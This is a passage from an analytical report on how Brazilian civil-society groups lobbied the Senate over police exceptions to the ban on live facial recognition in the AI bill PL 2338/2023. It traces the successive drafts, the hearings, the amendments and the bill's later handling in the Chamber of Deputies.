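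The request on credit scoring was more modest than in 2023, when the coalition used its technical note to call for a ban on the practice. Its demand for a complete ban on facial recognition had not softened. Guedes's priorities suggest that the coalition was willing to settle for regulation in some other areas.

The third hearing, on 3 July, was about how organisations should manage AI systems. Four of its eleven speakers came from the arts, including the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat, and others represented Google, the banks and start-ups. The chair introduced nobody as a speaker for the coalition. At the hearing, Gomes defended the commission's openness (Senado Federal, *19ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2024). He said that no bill in his five years in the Senate had had so many hearings, and that anyone who complained about a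 lack of access would struggle to prove it.

The number of hearings supports his claim about access, but it is weak evidence of how closely senators examined the ban. Speakers mostly gave prepared statements one after another. In the October hearings where Rodrigues and Silva spoke, no senator asked either of them to defend a ban without exceptions, or asked the officials why live identification was necessary.

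### Supporting the bill, opposing the exceptions

In July 2024 the coalition also published an open letter that called on the Senate to pass the bill and requested a ban on facial recognition in policing. As in Guedes's testimony, the coalition's support for the bill did not depend on Gomes accepting the ban.

The coalition had good reasons to want the bill to survive. It represented organisations concerned with consumers, workers, data protection and free expression, and many of them stood to gain from the bill even if the police kept using facial recognition. The bill's duties on public bodies could also have given the groups some way to challenge police systems. If the bill failed, the police would continue to use facial recognition without any of these rules, as they had for years.

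The bill was at real risk of failure or long delay. On 9 July Marcos Rogério, a senator from Gomes's own party, filed requests to postpone both the debate and the vote, and the commission put the bill off that day. The only hearing during the long pause that followed, on 4 September, was about self-regulation and good practice. The Senado Federal's list of speakers includes representatives of the National Confederation of Industry and of a technology trade association in Washington, but nobody speaking for the coalition. If the coalition had also opposed the bill, it would have helped people who wanted fewer restrictions on AI and had shown no interest in banning police cameras.

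Supporting the bill also made it easier to work with Gomes. On 3 July he distinguished between people who argued for changes within the legislative process and people who rejected the process. He compared the bill to a 400-metre hurdles race and complained about attempts to put all the hurdles in the last 100 metres. Guedes had placed the coalition in the first group by presenting it as a supporter asking for specific corrections.

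The drawback for the coalition was that Gomes could keep the police exceptions without losing its support. Carlos Viana, the commission's chair, told the hearing on 3 July that everyone in the discussion now backed the report, subject to the last necessary changes. Guedes had asked for the exceptions to be removed only the day before, and such a general claim of consensus could easily obscure her objection.

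A law with broad exceptions was a further risk for the campaign because it could give the police the legal authorisation that, by Moreira's account, they had lacked. The police could then defend their cameras by citing a statute that civil-society groups had urged the Senate to pass. A campaign concerned only with facial recognition might reasonably have preferred no law to that one, but a coalition with many other aims had more to lose without a law.

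Threatening to oppose the bill probably would not have secured the ban, though. The coalition had no votes in the Senate, and senators who wanted a weaker bill would have welcomed its opposition.

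## What each draft said and how the groups responded

Rodrigo Pacheco's bill of May 2023 would have allowed police to identify people live in public places under certain conditions. Article 15, in the text Senado Federal published, required "previsão em lei federal específica e autorização judicial" (provision in a specific federal law and a judge's authorisation). No such law existed, so if Congress had passed the bill in that form, police would have had to stop live matching until Congress passed one.

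This was close to the moratorium the campaign had rejected in 2022, because a later Congress could have lifted it. But it would have stopped the cameras in the meantime.

The judge's authorisation also had to relate to "persecução penal individualizada", the criminal prosecution of a particular person. The bill permitted three uses: the search for victims and missing people, the prosecution of crimes with a maximum sentence of more than two years, and crimes in progress. The requirement is hard to reconcile with the first use, since police may have no suspect, and with a camera that compares every passer-by with a long list of names.

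Article 15 covered only public security. A separate article listed biometric identification systems as high risk, whoever used them, so a shopping centre could have scanned its visitors if it met the extra duties for high-risk systems.

### The coalition's response in 2023

Coalizão Direitos na Rede published a letter of support for the bill on 14 June 2023, six weeks after Pacheco filed it. A favorable technical note followed in August. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), who wrote it at LAPIN for the coalition, called the bill more responsible than its predecessors. In their introduction, they named facial recognition, public security and excessive risk among the points that needed more debate.

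Their main evidence of bias was a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who tested software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ and found it more accurate for white men than for Black people and women. The groups added in their note that more than half of Brazilians describe themselves as Black or mixed-race. However, the study tested how well the software classified faces as male or female, which is a different task from matching a face to a watch list. It is therefore better evidence for a general suspicion of such software than for any estimate of wrongful stops.

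### The draft of April 2024

Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur, reversed the structure of the rule in his preliminary text of 24 April 2024. It stated that live remote identification in publicly accessible spaces "é proibido, com exceção das seguintes hipóteses" (is prohibited, except in the following cases) and listed four exceptions. The campaign, the coalition and their allies reproduced the article in their joint submission of 9 May and struck out all four exceptions.

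| | Pacheco's bill, May 2023 | Gomes's draft, April 2024 | The groups' version, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | Allowed on conditions | Prohibited, with exceptions | Prohibited |
| Who must obey it | Public security bodies | Everyone | Everyone |
| Specific federal law | Required | Not required | Not relevant |
| Judge's authorisation | Required in every case | Required for investigations and criminal proceedings | Not relevant |
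| Investigating crimes | Maximum sentence above two years | All but minor offences, if other evidence is unavailable | Not allowed |
| Crimes in progress | Any crime | Maximum sentence above two years | Not allowed |
| Victims and missing people | Allowed | Allowed, as are serious and imminent threats to life or safety | Not allowed |
| Fugitives and arrest warrants | Not listed | Allowed | Not allowed |
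| Official's review of the match | Before any action against the person | Required, with no time specified | Not relevant |

Gomes's draft was stricter than Pacheco's bill in that it applied to private users and excluded minor crimes in progress from its exceptions. But it was much more permissive in the cases that mattered most to police. Pacheco's bill had no separate exception for serving arrest warrants, which is mostly what police in Bahia and São Paulo use their systems for. Gomes's draft would have let them continue without waiting for a new law or asking a judge to approve the use of the cameras.

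The change in the last row of the table could also have affected police stops. Pacheco's bill required the responsible official to review the software's match "antes da tomada de qualquer ação" (before taking any action) against the person identified. Gomes kept the review but dropped those words. Officers could then have argued that they complied even if they stopped someone first and checked afterwards, as police in Aracaju did with João Antônio Trindade Bastos at the football final that same month. The groups did not raise this change in their submission.

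Coalizão Direitos na Rede and the other signatories did object to the loss of the federal-law requirement. They wrote that Gomes had removed the minimal guarantees in Pacheco's bill and widened the permitted uses. They were therefore defending part of Pacheco's clause, although it also fell short of what they wanted. They may have seen it as a fallback, but they didn't offer it as one, and their proposed wording contained no exceptions.

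They also warned that the exception for crimes in progress could greatly increase the number of Brazilians in biometric databases. This is plausible because a person filmed committing a robbery may not be on any watch list, so police who wanted to identify them immediately would need a database covering much more of the population.

The consumer institute Idec, a member of the coalition, had sent Gomes a separate submission the day before. Idec (2024) called the exceptions a critical point. It also asked for credit scoring to count as high risk and for all AI systems to be subject to strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove fault.

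### What changed by June

The joint submission contained three other major requests, and by 18 June Gomes had largely met all of them.

The April draft prohibited autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, only if they lacked meaningful human control, had unpredictable or indiscriminate effects, or violated international humanitarian law. The groups proposed deleting these conditions so that the prohibition would cover every autonomous weapon. The text of 18 June banned them outright, which Paula Guedes welcomed at the July hearing.

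This concession was probably easier for Gomes than a ban on police cameras would have been. As the groups had pointed out, the April draft already excluded national defence from the law, so the ban would have had little effect on the armed forces. They also worried that the draft could allow police to use such weapons inside Brazil. State governments, however, had already bought facial recognition systems and were publicising the resulting arrests.

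Gomes also restored a list of high-risk uses. His April draft had replaced Pacheco's list with 13 criteria and left regulators to decide which systems met them. The groups wanted the law to name the uses, so that companies and public bodies would know their duties from the start. Under the April draft, regulators were to consider medical systems only where they threatened someone's physical integrity. In response, the groups cited software that calculated kidney function differently for Black patients and kept them at the bottom of transplant lists for years.

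The groups put back ten of Pacheco's fourteen categories. Besides biometric identification, they left out three categories of police and investigative software because they said the draft already prohibited predictive policing. But the draft prohibited only software that assessed the risk of someone committing an offence. It did not prohibit tools that search large datasets for unknown patterns in crime or tools that assess the credibility of evidence, which were two of the categories left out. Regulators could still have classed both as high risk, but the groups' list would not have required them to.

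The restored list still omitted credit scoring. Senator Alessandro Vieira, who had nominated coalition speakers for the hearings, filed an amendment on credit assessment on 18 June, but Gomes never accepted it.

The groups also asked Gomes to extend the prohibitions in Article 13 from using a system to developing and distributing it. They argued that it made no sense to ban a use as intolerable while allowing companies to build and sell the product. Gomes agreed and accepted an amendment from Vieira that made the change. However, the April draft's separate article on live identification still prohibited only its use.

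### Vieira's amendments

In the formal report of 7 June, *Parecer*, Gomes (2024) considered six amendments to Pacheco's bill. Vieira filed 14 more on 11 June. According to the Senado Federal's official record, Gomes accepted seven of them in full and four in part.

Vieira's amendment no. 8 appears in the record as "Vedação de desenvolvimento, distribuição e aplicação" (prohibition of development, distribution and application). The groups had asked Gomes to add the same three terms to Article 13 a month earlier. Gomes accepted the amendment in full on 18 June and kept it among the accepted amendments until the commission's vote. He also moved live identification into Article 13, so any extension of that article's prohibitions would also cover live identification, apart from the exceptions.

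Amendment no. 10 dealt directly with facial recognition, on the assumption that police would keep using it. Its label calls for "cautela e discrição" (caution and discretion) when officers approach and escort a person the system has recognised. Gomes accepted it in part. Vieira represents Sergipe, where police had marched Bastos out of the stands less than two months before. The amendment seems to fit that case closely. A discreet approach would have spared Bastos some of the humiliation, but the software would still have picked him out and officers would have stopped him.

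Vieira was the senator who most visibly helped the coalition, but none of his 14 amendments is labeled as removing the exceptions. The one he filed on facial recognition covered how police should act after a match.

### Did the groups cause these changes?

Amendment no. 8 is the best evidence that the coalition influenced the text, because its wording is similar to the coalition's submission. Vieira knew the coalition's speakers and filed the amendment soon after the submission, and Gomes accepted it. But the record doesn't show who drafted the amendment, and another organisation may have made the same request.

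The evidence that the submission influenced the other changes is weaker. Gomes banned autonomous weapons outright within six weeks of receiving it, so it may have influenced him, but the ban could have had other causes. He had even more reasons besides the submission to restore the high-risk list, since Pacheco's bill and the EU's AI Act already contained one.

In October 2023, Fernanda Rodrigues told senators that Brazil should reject predictive policing entirely. Pacheco's bill classed software that predicts who will offend as high risk, and Gomes's April draft prohibited it. The draft's match with her request doesn't prove that she influenced it. Her testimony may have helped, but Gomes could also have taken the idea from the EU's AI Act, which restricts such software. The joint submission can't have caused the change, because Gomes had already made it before 9 May.

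The evidence is clearer that the groups did not get the exceptions removed. They asked Gomes to delete them in May, and Guedes was still asking for their deletion on 2 July.

### From July to the final vote

At the 4 July meeting, senators heard that Gomes would read a supplement rather than a new report, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024). Four days later Vieira filed another amendment, no. 133, labelled "Retorno do art. 13" (return of Article 13). Article 13 listed the prohibited uses in both the April draft and the final text, so he may have been trying to undo a change to that list. Gomes accepted part of the amendment on 28 November but had dropped it by 3 December.

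The bill had barely moved in the meantime. When the commission met on 28 November, the chair welcomed Gomes back from almost five months of leave, according to the Senado Federal transcript. Gomes presented his revised text that day. The next day, the coalition published a note, "Regular para promover uma IA responsável e protetiva de direitos" (Regulate to promote responsible AI that protects rights), with a subtitle that described setbacks and threats in the bill as well as guarantees of rights.

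By then the coalition's members had to defend the bill against industry. Data Privacy Brasil, which had signed the campaign's open letter, backed the revised text on 3 December despite what it considered setbacks for workers. Its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) accused industrial companies and technology platforms of trying to weaken the bill by deleting the copyright chapter, exempting stages of development from impact assessment, and removing a rule on algorithms that hold people's attention. The statement shows which parts of the bill the organisation thought were in danger that week. It doesn't mention facial recognition, but this doesn't mean that the organisation had changed its mind about the ban.

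André Fernandes, director of IP.rec and a member of the coalition, spoke to Brasil de Fato about police use of facial recognition, which he said was especially dangerous for Black people and residents of poor urban areas. He saw progress in the new text but complained that Gomes had taken many systems out of the high-risk category and turned binding rules into good practices.

Fernandes also said, in the reporter's paraphrase, that police should use facial recognition only with a judge's authorisation and a basis in law. This position was softer than the campaign's and very close to Pacheco's original clause, although IP.rec had signed the 2022 letter, which rejected all such safeguards. The interview suggests that at least one prominent member of the coalition could accept a law short of a total ban, but the reporter may have simplified his view, and one interview doesn't establish that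 the coalition was divided.

Senators had one more chance to change the clause, through floor amendments. Humberto Costa of the left-wing Workers' Party filed amendments 216 to 218 on 5 December. The record gives a subject only for no. 218, which was about the integrity of information. Rogério Carvalho, from the same party, filed no. 243 with 13 other senators, including the conservatives Damares Alves and Magno Malta. Its label mentions children and adolescents but not biometrics.

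In May the groups had also asked for stronger protection for children, partly because schools were using facial recognition, but nothing in the record connects amendment no. 243 to that request. The Workers' Party asked for a separate vote on the amendment, then withdrew the request. It did not use the request to force a vote on the police exceptions. Gomes recommended rejecting all four amendments.

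The Senate passed a text that classed live identification as an excessive risk but made exceptions that let police use it. Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* argues that these exceptions cover every current use in Brazilian policing and criminal prosecution. The group campaigns for open government and is a critic of the clause. If it is right, the Senate text would let police keep searching crowds for people with outstanding warrants, which Pacheco's bill would have stopped until Congress passed a specific law.

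### In the Chamber of Deputies

The coalition renewed its demand for a ban once the bill reached the Chamber. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) complained that the exceptions defeated the rule's purpose by legalising much of what police already did. It also said the Senate had left a "limbo normativo" (regulatory limbo) by not specifying what level of risk the permitted uses carried or which duties applied to them. The groups' own request to remove biometric identification from the high-risk criteria could have left a similar gap if Gomes had granted it but kept the exceptions.

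The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, wanted to loosen the clause further. He called the Senate's text "too restrictive" and said limits on facial recognition would harm public security. Transparência Brasil protested his plan in December 2025. The Senate's record of PL 2338/2023 ends in March 2025, when the Senate sent the bill to the Chamber.

The Chamber also sent the Senate a separate bill, PL 1828/2023, introduced by deputy Rodrigo Gambale. It sets general rules for facial recognition and other automated biometric identification by public bodies and operators of essential public services. The bill reached the Senate at the end of August 2026 and was awaiting referral on 1 September, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2023). Pacheco's original clause would have required a specific federal law before police could use live identification, and this bill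 might have served as that law.
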